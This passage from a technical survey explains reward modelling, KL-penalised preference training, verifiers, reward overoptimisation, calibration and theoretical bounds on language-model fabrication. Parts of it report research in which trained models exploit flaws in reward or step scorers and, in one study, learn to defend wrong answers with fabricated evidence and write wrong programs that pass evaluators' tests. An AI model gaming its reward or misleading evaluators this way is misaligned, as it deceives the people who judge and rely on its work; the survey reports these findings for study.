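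$$P(y^+ \succ y^-) = \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big) \qquad\qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If both score the same, the loss is 0.69.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to the score of every reply would not change it. A reward model trained this way learns which of two replies is better, but not whether either is acceptable. Suppose an annotator compares two biographies of Adam Kalai that give different invented birthdays, can't check either date, and picks the better-written one. Training on that label raises the score of a reply that contains a fabrication.

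### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

The language model then trains to produce replies with high rewards. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) were among the first to do this with a KL penalty. The reference model is usually the version from before this training. For a given prompt, the objective is

$$J(p) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

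The second expectation is the KL divergence from the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets its price. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, show how to find the best possible distribution by rewriting this objective. Define

$$p^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)} \qquad\qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} p_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y')/\beta\big)$$

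Taking logarithms gives $R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Substituting this for the reward, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(p) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\!\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p^{*}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The first term does not depend on $p$. The second is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from $p^*$, which is zero only when $p = p^*$. So $p^*$ is the unique optimum, regardless of the training algorithm. The formula given earlier for reward training is the case $\beta = 1$.

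The table applies it to the birthday example from the discussion of energies, where the reference model gives a fabricated date a probability of 0.6.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Fabricated date | True date | "Not sure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1 for any date | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 1 for the true date only | 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 1 for the true date only | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 |

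If annotators simply like specific answers, training on complete replies raises the fabrication rate from 60% to 81%. The same objective lowers the rate when the reward is for the true date. "Not sure" becomes less probable in both cases because it earns no reward.

Blondel and colleagues describe fitting a softmax network to the globally normalised $p^*$ as distilling an energy-based model into an autoregressive one, meaning one that generates token by token. Prefix probabilities show what the network would have to learn:

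$$p^{*}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = p_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\; \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid x, y_{\le t}\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\exp(R/\beta) \mid x, y_{<t}\big]}$$

Each expectation averages over all the ways the reference model might finish the reply. A token gains probability if replies that continue from it tend to receive higher rewards than replies that continue from other tokens. The network estimates the ratio of these averages from samples, so it only approximates $p^*$.

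The same algebra makes it possible to train on preferences without a separate reward model. In the Bradley–Terry formula, both replies answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate:

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

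Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023. The comparison term that Tang and colleagues used against fabricated translations has the same form as the DPO objective, but without the reference model.

### Verifiers for arithmetic

School arithmetic is easier to score than conversation because a program can compare the final answer with the correct one. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected GSM8K, a dataset of about 8,500 word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They were concerned that a solution with an early mistake rarely reaches the correct answer.

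"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" (Cobbe et al., 2021) describes a system with two networks. The first, a generator, was a version of GPT-3 trained on written solutions. It produced 100 solutions to every training problem, and each was labeled according to whether its final answer was right. The second network, a verifier, learned to predict this label. For each test problem, the system sampled 100 solutions and returned the one the verifier rated most likely to be correct.

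After every token, the verifier estimates the probability that the solution is correct, although the label applies to the whole solution. A verifier that predicted only once, at the end, learned faster at first but soon overfitted and finished less accurate. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that predicting after every token encourages the network to evaluate the reasoning instead of memorising final answers.

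When trained on the full dataset, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each problem once. Cobbe and colleagues compare the gain to making the model 30 times larger, though the smaller system also had to write 100 solutions per problem. The verifier did not help when there were few training problems.

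Accuracy rose with the number of candidate solutions up to about 400, then began to fall. A larger sample is more likely to contain a correct solution, but also more likely to contain a wrong one that gets a very high score. Choosing the answer by a vote among several top-ranked solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five out of 100 candidates and about 30 out of 3,200.

Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that verifiers often rely on coarse cues, because a large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. The labels were imperfect too, since a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct.

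### When judging is easier than generating

Verifiers are useful because checking an answer can take less skill than finding it. One competition problem asks for the odd number $t$ between 0 and 23 for which $t(t+2)$ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. A generator based on GPT-4 solved it in 5.8% of attempts. Checking the answer 17 takes one multiplication and one division: 17 × 19 = 323, which is 14 × 23 + 1. A verifier also has the whole solution and can reject it after finding one mistake, whereas the generator has to get every step right. At 90% accuracy per step, the generator would complete eight steps correctly 43% of the time.

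This advantage largely disappears for isolated facts. Nothing in the answer "3 July" shows that it is not Kalai's birthday, so a judge without access to a source would have to know the birthday to catch the error, just as the model would have to know it to answer correctly.

Like any reranker, a verifier can only choose among the answers the generator produces. If each sample has a probability $q$ of being right, the probability that at least one of $n$ independent samples is right is $1-(1-q)^n$. With $q$ = 1%, 16 samples contain a right answer only 15% of the time. In the other 85% of cases, even a perfect verifier returns a wrong answer if it has to choose one. When there is a right answer, it usually has to outscore 15 wrong ones. If it outscored each of them with an independent probability of 0.95, it would be chosen 46% of the time, and the whole system would be right about 7% of the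 time. With 400 samples, a right answer is present 98% of the time, but it has to outscore hundreds of wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning has the same limit. If all 16 sampled replies are wrong and get a reward of 0, their average is also 0, and REINFORCE makes no update when it uses that average as its baseline. A reranker can abstain when every candidate scores badly, as suggested above, but this works more naturally with a verifier, whose output estimates the probability that a reply is correct. A reward model fitted to comparisons gives scores with no fixed zero point, so a threshold chosen for one prompt may be meaningless for another.

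### Scoring the outcome or each step

Checking only the final answer can show that a solution failed, but not where. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared a scorer trained on final answers with one trained on human judgments of each step. It used MATH, a set of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. People marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and, for most of the data, stopped at the first mistake. They produced about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. To make the labels more informative, the researchers mainly selected solutions that the current scorer rated highly but whose final answers were wrong.

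The step scorer rates a whole solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step is correct. Nine steps at 0.98 and one at 0.05 give 0.04, so a single bad step can give the whole solution a low score. Once a solution contains an error, every continuation of it can score low, as in the parsers that estimated after each decision whether the structure so far was correct.

The step scorer selected a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem. It did better than the outcome scorer at every number of candidates, and its lead grew with that number. The table gives results on exams published after the generator's training data was collected, with 100 candidates per question. Majority voting takes the most common final answer without using a scorer.

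| Exam | Outcome scorer | Step scorer | Majority vote | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% | 45 |
| AP Chemistry | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% | 60 |
| AP Physics | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 45 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% | 84 |
| All | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% | 234 |

These two scorers had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They used the large step scorer in place of human labellers and trained smaller scorers on identical sets of solutions. Step labels still gave the best results. Whole-solution labels from the large scorer, which can reject a right answer with faulty reasoning, worked better than labels based only on the final answer. Step labels therefore help partly because they are cleaner and partly because they show where the error is. An earlier comparison on school arithmetic, by Uesato and colleagues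 in 2022, had found little difference in final accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to its smaller set of step-level data.

On the easiest problems, the outcome scorer's accuracy fell slightly as the number of candidates grew, as it had for Cobbe and colleagues, while the step scorer's did not. But the step scorer only chose among solutions from a fixed generator. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not train the generator to earn high step scores, and such training is much more likely to exploit a scorer's weaknesses.

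Later work found weaknesses in step scorers. *VeriGate* (2026) cites evidence from 2025 that models trained directly on step scores exploit regular flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step scorers usually fail to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticise each step. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes the underlying problem that a trained step scorer predicts correctness without checking it, and proposes using programmed checks instead where the task allows.

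### Too much optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect for reward models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they replaced human annotators with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the scores its replies received from the gold model.

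They measured the amount of optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. For best-of-$n$ selection, which returns the candidate with the highest proxy score, the divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. It is 1.8 for 16 candidates and about 10 for 60,000. The gold score, measured as a gain over the initial model, followed two different curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

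The left-hand formula is for best-of-$n$ and the right-hand one for reinforcement learning. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy's size and training data, and this $\beta$ is not the price of the KL penalty. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the point where further optimisation starts to do harm:

$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}} \qquad\qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right)$$

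With illustrative values of 1 for $\alpha_{\text{bon}}$ and 0.2 for $\beta_{\text{bon}}$, the gold score peaks at a gain of 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates. At 60,000 candidates the gain falls to 1.16, even though the proxy score of the selected reply is still rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data for up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

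Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise with the same variance, and both are normally distributed. A reply that scores 4 points above the mean on the proxy is then expected to score 2 points above the mean on the gold score. As the proxy score rises, the expected gold score rises half as fast, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues conclude from the observed decline that the errors must be distributed differently or that the proxy must also fail in some other way.

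Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons improved the results, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty made training settle earlier, much like stopping sooner, but did not raise the gold score at any given distance from the initial model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. The gold score also came from a model of human preferences, so the experiment measured how far outputs departed from those preferences and did not test whether they were true.

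Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. They assume that the true rewards of replies are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation $s$. Let $K$ be the allowed KL divergence and $M$ the number of comparisons. A standard inequality limits the average gain to at most $K/t + ts^2/2$ for every positive $t$, and choosing the best $t$ gives $s\sqrt{2K}$. This accounts for the initial rise with $\sqrt{K}$. The data impose a second limit because $M$ comparisons involve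 at most $2M$ different replies, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows only with $\sqrt{\log M}$. If a share $p$ of all replies is relevant to a given prompt, the two limits together are

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; s\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

One experiment used proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons from a gold model with 70 billion. For the smallest proxy, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 99.0% for a curve in $\log M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would increase it by only about 40%. Collecting more human comparisons is therefore a slow way to make strong optimisation safe.

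### Preferences that favour accurate answers

Preference training can make a model more accurate when the preferred texts are chosen for their accuracy. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian and colleagues (2023) generated ten short biographies for each of 355 well-known people and six answers to each of six questions about 200 medical conditions. They scored these texts automatically. One of their measures was FactScore, which breaks a text into claims and checks them against Wikipedia. They then paired texts from the same group, marked the one with the better score as preferred, and trained models on the pairs with DPO. The training used no human labels, and the tuned models made fewer factual errors.

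The pairs had the same form as ordinary preference data, but a text was preferred because a source supported it rather than because a rater approved of it. The judge needed an article to consult, so the researchers chose people and conditions with Wikipedia pages. *Mask-DPO* (2025) replaced the single score with finer annotations of factual errors. Because the annotating model had also supplied the training signal, the evaluation used FactScore as a second measure to guard against reward hacking.

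Some evidence also suggests that training can improve factual consistency without an explicit factual target. *Empathy by Design* (2025), a study of healthcare dialogue, found that preference training raised automatic measures of factual consistency by about 7–10% on average. The study was narrow, and one of its measures was a rating from another language model.

### Post-training and calibration

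A model can become more accurate while its probabilities become a worse guide to its accuracy. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gave an early sign of this. The pretrained model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but the match was much weaker after post-training. Leng and colleagues cite the report among the evidence that training on human feedback makes models overconfident, possibly by sharpening their probabilities. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that GPT-4 was right on 93% of the answers to which it gave an average probability of 0.96, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5. But that result compares two generations of model, so it cannot isolate the effect of post-training.

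*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared Mistral-7B at three stages of training. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning were reasonably well calibrated, but the version with additional DPO training was significantly miscalibrated. The paper's explanation is that next-token prediction uses a proper loss, whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true ones, while DPO's loss is not proper.

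The formula for $p^*$ shows how even an accurate reward can damage calibration. Suppose that, given only the question, answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B 40%. A model that fits the log-likelihood objective perfectly gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the expected rewards are also 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds in favour of A rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × $e^{2}$, or about 11, and its probability rises to 0.92. Sampled answers become more accurate on average because the model chooses A more often, but its probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty, since A is still right only 60% of the time.

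### Confident wording and persuasive errors

In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that training on human preferences inherently produces fabrication, because annotators favour fluent, complete answers over admissions of ignorance. The paper is a philosophical essay with no new measurements. Results from Tian and colleagues count against the strongest version of this claim, since preference training reduced errors when the preferences favoured accurate answers. Two experiments from 2024 show how preference training can lead to fabrication when they do not.

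Leng and colleagues tested whether reward models are biased towards confidence. They took replies from a standard test set, attached a random confidence score to each, and compared the rewards for identical text with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3). The reward models consistently preferred high confidence, even when the reply was the worse one in its original pair. They also found that language models trained on preferences gave mostly high confidence scores for their own answers, while the same models before that training used more of the scale.

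One of their repairs trains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good replies and low confidence on bad ones. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its output during training:

$$r = \hat r + w\,(\hat r - \bar r)\,(c - 0.5)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for the reply without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, $c$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is 2. If a reply's reward is 1 and the average is 2, a stated confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to 0.2, and one of 0.1 raises it to 1.8. With the retrained reward model, Llama 3's calibration error on GSM8K was 6.44 percentage points lower than with standard training, and its accuracy was 2.73 points higher. Neither repair uses correct answers, so both train the model to be confident when the reward model rates its reply highly. A convincing fabrication with an above-average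 reward would get a higher reward if it were stated confidently.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people are vulnerable in the same way. They trained one model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one that imitated judgments of this task and one that had learned general preferences from a public chatbot comparison site. They rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually tried only a few simple cases.

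People then judged outputs from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten minutes for each program. The last column of the table covers only items the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
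| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up by 18.3 points |

Training hardly changed correctness. Afterward, the question-answering model defended wrong answers with selective or fabricated evidence and consistent but untrue arguments. The programs became harder to read and often passed the evaluators' own tests despite being wrong.

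The models were small by current standards, and the time limits matter because three minutes is not enough to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens carefully. But preference data also often comes from quick judgments by people who cannot check everything. The programming result shows that human judgment is not essential to the effect. The full set of available tests, averaging 34 per problem, would have rejected those programs, but the reward used only two.

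## A statistical lower bound on fabrication, 2023 to 2026

Preference training and verifiers start from a pretrained model that already fabricates. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) asked how much of this fabrication pretraining would cause under ideal conditions. They assume error-free training text, an unchanging world, and no misleading prompts. They prove that even then, a model that predicts text well must state falsehoods at a certain rate.

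The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which do not follow from any rule or from other facts. One example in the paper is a sentence saying that a certain woman had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People write many sentences like this, so a good predictor of text has to give them some probability. But if a model makes one up, it is almost certainly false. Arithmetic is different because a model can learn the rules, so there is no statistical reason for it to get 572 < 120523 wrong.

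### Facts that appear only once

A well-fitted model has to assign some probability to facts that are missing from its training data. Alan Turing estimated this probability as the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. To see why this works, we can set aside one training example at random. Its fact is new to the remaining examples only if it appears in none of them. If that is true of 20% of the examples, about 20% of future examples should also contain new facts.

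The model therefore gives about 20% of its probability to statements it has never seen. It cannot tell which of them are true, and nearly all of them are false. With a probability of at least 99%, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

$$\text{fabrication rate} \;\ge\; \text{share seen once} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible falsehoods}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

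where $n$ is the number of training documents. Calibration here applies to statements, not tokens. If a model is calibrated, any group of statements that it considers equally probable makes up the same share of its output as of real text. The last two terms are tiny when falsehoods vastly outnumber facts and the training collection is large. Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model that fabricates at close to this rate, so no much higher bound can hold in general.

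### Turning a language model into a classifier

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues derived a more general bound by comparing generation with Is-It-Valid, the task of classifying texts as valid or erroneous. Suppose there are $K$ valid texts and $M$ erroneous ones, all plausible, with "I don't know" counted as valid. Half the test items are valid texts drawn from the same distribution $p$ as the training data, and half are erroneous texts drawn uniformly at random.

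Any language model can do this through its probabilities. If it gives a text a probability $\hat p(y)$ above $1/M$, the label is "valid", and otherwise it is "error". Let $\text{err}_{\text{IIV}}$ be the share of test items that get the wrong label, and let $\text{err}$ be the probability that the model generates an erroneous text. Then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{IIV}} - \frac{K}{M} - \delta \qquad\qquad \delta = |\hat p(T) - p(T)|$$

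where $T$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The ratio $K/M$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration at this one threshold: it is the difference between how often the model generates texts from $T$ and how often such texts occur in the training distribution.

The proof treats texts above and below the threshold separately. An erroneous text above the threshold adds more than $1/M$ to the model's error rate but only $1/(2M)$ to the classifier's, which gives the factor of 2. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid texts it rejects. If these make up a share $q$ of the training distribution, they add $q/2$ to the classifier's error rate. The model must generate texts from below the threshold with probability at least $q - \delta$. Valid texts account for at most $K/M$ of that probability, because there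 are only $K$ of them and each has probability at most $1/M$, and errors account for the rest.

The table applies the bound to one person's birthday. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies (the true date and "I don't know"). The training distribution always gives the true date.

| What the model replies | Classifier's error rate | $\delta$ | Lower bound | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
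| Any of the 365 dates, equally often | 0.50 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| Always the same wrong date | 0.50 | 1 | None | 1 |
| Always "I don't know" | 0.50 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Always the true date | 0 | 0 | None | 0 |

In the first row, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier rejects them all, including the true one, so it misclassifies every valid item and no erroneous ones. In the second and third rows, $\delta$ is large, so errors are no longer guaranteed, but only the model that abstains avoids them.

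### What the 20% figure means

For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random and independently of all the others. Each training example gives either that answer or an abstention. If $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question, and $M$ is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, then with a probability of at least 99%

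$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{M} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The proof, in the supplement by Kalai and colleagues, uses the fact that training cannot depend on an answer missing from the data, so the missing birthdays can be treated as if they were drawn after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 100 of the 365 dates. It rejects the true date with probability 265/365 and accepts, on average, 100/365 of the wrong ones. These two error rates add up to one however many dates the classifier accepts, so their average, the classifier's error rate on an unseen birthday, is one half. Doubling this gives one, so the bound on $\text{err}$ starts from the total probability of questions whose answers the model has never seen, which $s$ estimates.

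Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model (one with only pretraining) should fabricate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The 20% bound is approximate, since the formula gives 18% minus the miscalibration with 100 million training examples and less than 8% with one million.

The 20% is also a share of training examples, not of people. If 20 million people's birthdays appear once each and another 2 million people's appear 40 times each, there are 100 million examples. Only 20% of them contain a fact that appears once, although 91% of the people appear only once. The bound likewise applies to questions that come up as often as they do in the training distribution. The birthdays seen once are used to estimate how many questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The bound doesn't imply that the model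 will get the once-seen birthdays wrong, since it could memorise them all.

### Global normalisation and the bound

Both proofs hold regardless of how the model calculates its probabilities, as long as it assigns a probability to every text and the total is one. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply the result to density estimation in general, meaning any method that fits a probability distribution to data. A globally normalised model that assigns the same probabilities as a locally normalised one fabricates equally often.

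Likelihood training pushes $\delta$ towards zero, although global normalisation could still help if it made $\delta$ larger in a useful way. Kalai and colleagues multiply the probabilities of the texts above the threshold by a factor $s$, then rescale all probabilities to sum to one. They show that the slope of the average negative log-likelihood with respect to $s$, measured at $s = 1$, has magnitude $\delta$. If $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so training has not finished. A flexible enough energy-based model can make this change by subtracting $\log s$ from the energy of every text above the threshold. Fitting such a model by likelihood therefore removes this miscalibration, as it does in an ordinary language model, and the same bound applies.

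This is strong evidence that scoring whole texts would not by itself prevent fabrication, but it does not show that generating text token by token is harmless. Kalai and Vempala discuss the suggestion that a model may write a plausible opening that has no true continuation. They reply that this cannot be a purely statistical effect, because the token-level and whole-text likelihoods are the same objective, but they accept that limited computation may cause it in transformers. The bound is a minimum, and other kinds of errors can add to it.

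### When an external scorer can help

A reward model or verifier can lower the fabrication rate below this minimum, because training against its scores no longer fits the model to the distribution of the text. Whether it does depends on the information available to the scorer. If the scorer's training data also lacks Kalai's birthday, the argument about drawing the answer after training applies to the scorer too, and the date it scores highest has a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

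Even an endless list of true statements is not always enough to detect whether a model ever produces false ones. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) prove in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* that detection from true statements alone is impossible for most collections of possible truths. Suppose the statements are whole numbers, and either all of them are true or all but one are. However long the list gets, a number that has not appeared yet may be false or may just come later. No detector can therefore be sure of eventually settling on the right verdict about a model that outputs every number.

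If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, it can always succeed eventually. Karbasi and colleagues see this as theoretical support for training on human feedback. But their detector checks whether the model can produce any statement already labelled false, and the proof assumes that every possible statement eventually appears with a label. It would catch "3 July" only after someone had labelled that date as wrong for Kalai. The theorem does not show that labels for other people's birthdays would help, and for arbitrary facts they would not.

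Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for fabrications that contradict a source text, because a system can check its output against the source and discard the failures. The invented translations in the minimum risk training experiments were of this kind, so reducing them is compatible with the bound. Kalai and Vempala also argue that looking up references in a database could prevent models from inventing books and articles, even if the database contains only facts from the training data. Most publications appear in several places, so the bound does not explain why models invent references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

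A scorer without the missing fact can still help by preferring "I don't know" to every date. It only has to detect that the model has no basis for an answer. Kalai and colleagues use abstention to respond to claims that fabrication is inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, and otherwise says "I don't know". This system never fabricates, but it is a poor model of its training text, so $\delta$ must be large.

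Search tools can supply missing facts, but Kalai and colleagues caution that they do not remove the incentive to guess when a search finds nothing. Search also may not fix errors caused by a poor model. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The company's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

### Testing the assumptions

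The lower bound assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real text contains misprints and misconceptions, which a model can learn, so Kalai and colleagues expect higher error rates in practice. But Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that other features of real text could lower the minimum. Documents usually contain several facts, for example, and many facts are more predictable than the theory assumes, such as what a person who eats the same lunch every day had on a given day.

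The fixed set of plausible texts leaves out nonsense, but the theorem still holds if nonsense counts as an error. The size of the set matters more. A true-or-false question has only one wrong answer, so $K/M$ is at least 1 and the main bound guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. The theorem about arbitrary facts also assumes that each fact has only one possible wording, and it treats a long biography with one false date as an error.

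Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship between once-seen facts, calibration and fabrication. They trained simple bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. They varied the share of facts seen once from 0% to 100% by changing how often records were repeated. The fabrication rate rose roughly linearly with that share, from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration rose too, so a 50% fabrication rate is compatible with the bound even when every fact appears only once.

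The researchers then deliberately made models less calibrated. In one experiment, they fine-tuned T5-Small, a small transformer, on invented biographies, 27.65% of which appeared only once. Late in training they repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times, and the fabrication rate fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, though it would have kept improving without the repetition. In two GPT-2 models, repetition at the start of training reduced fabrication by 8–10%, but repetition at the end increased it.

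All of these transformers were trained with the ordinary token-level loss, so fabrication fell without any sequence-level objective. Miao and Kearns warn that the models may become biased towards the repeated facts. Their experiments also used small models and highly structured data. The reviewers' initials and affiliations in the published paper match those of Kalai and Vempala, so this was not an entirely independent test of the theory.

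Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid fabrication just by giving up calibration. They use the 2023 framework, in which every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true. A model "innovates" if it assigns any probability to such statements. If there are at most $K$ facts and $U$ unseen statements, a model that innovates fabricates with probability at least $1 - K/U$, whether or not it is calibrated. With 1,000 facts and a million unseen statements, this lower bound is 99.9%.

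How often the model fabricates depends on how often it produces unseen statements. With the same numbers, there is a 99% chance that at least 90% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements falls on false ones. Miscalibration therefore helps only if it moves probability away from unseen statements. In the table above, the model that always gives the same wrong date is badly calibrated and still always wrong. Das and Srivastava add that feedback on whether statements are true could reduce fabrication while still letting a model say new things. Their result also assumes that all unseen statements are equally credible, which fails wherever a model can learn a rule.

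### Changes in the *Nature* version

*Nature* published a revised version of the 2025 paper in April 2026. The new title is about evaluation, and the text gives more prominence to next-word prediction as a source of "statistical pressure" towards fabrication. The main theorem is the same. It applies to any probability distribution over texts, and its proof does not use word-by-word prediction, so the new emphasis does not mean that predicting one word at a time is to blame. Kalai and colleagues also write that models should be poorly calibrated after alignment training, because they should not fabricate.

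The new version proposes that test questions state the penalty for wrong answers, and it adds an experiment with four models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, the system returned the first answer; otherwise it abstained. This method uses no outside information, but it can detect guessing because two random guesses at a birthday agree only one time in 365. For Gemini 3 Pro, the reported scores imply that wrong answers fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while correct answers fell from 71% to 61%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20% and correct ones from 37% to 34%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so the method would lower their scores on a leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy alone.

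## How far label bias applies to large language models, 2024 to 2026

The 2016 theorem on label bias doesn't apply to a chat model, because the model processes the entire prompt before generating anything. But the model still chooses the first token of its reply before generating the rest. Whether that choice can take the rest into account depends on what the model's logits contain.

### Logits that include the future

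Blondel and colleagues give an exact recipe for turning a globally normalised model into a locally normalised one. Suppose the global model gives each token an immediate score $r$ and ranks complete replies by the sum of these scores. If it scores only complete replies, the last token can carry the whole score. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the logit $q$ that a local model needs for the same token is

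$$q(y_{\le t}) = r(y_{\le t}) + V(y_{\le t}) \qquad\qquad V(y_{\le t}) = \log \sum_{v} \exp q(y_{\le t}, v)$$

The term $V$ combines the scores of everything that could follow the token. The end marker has no continuations, so its logit equals its immediate score. The table shows this calculation for two-token replies that start with A or B.

| First token | Immediate score | Scores of its two continuations | $V$ | Logit $q$ | Probability from immediate scores | Correct probability |
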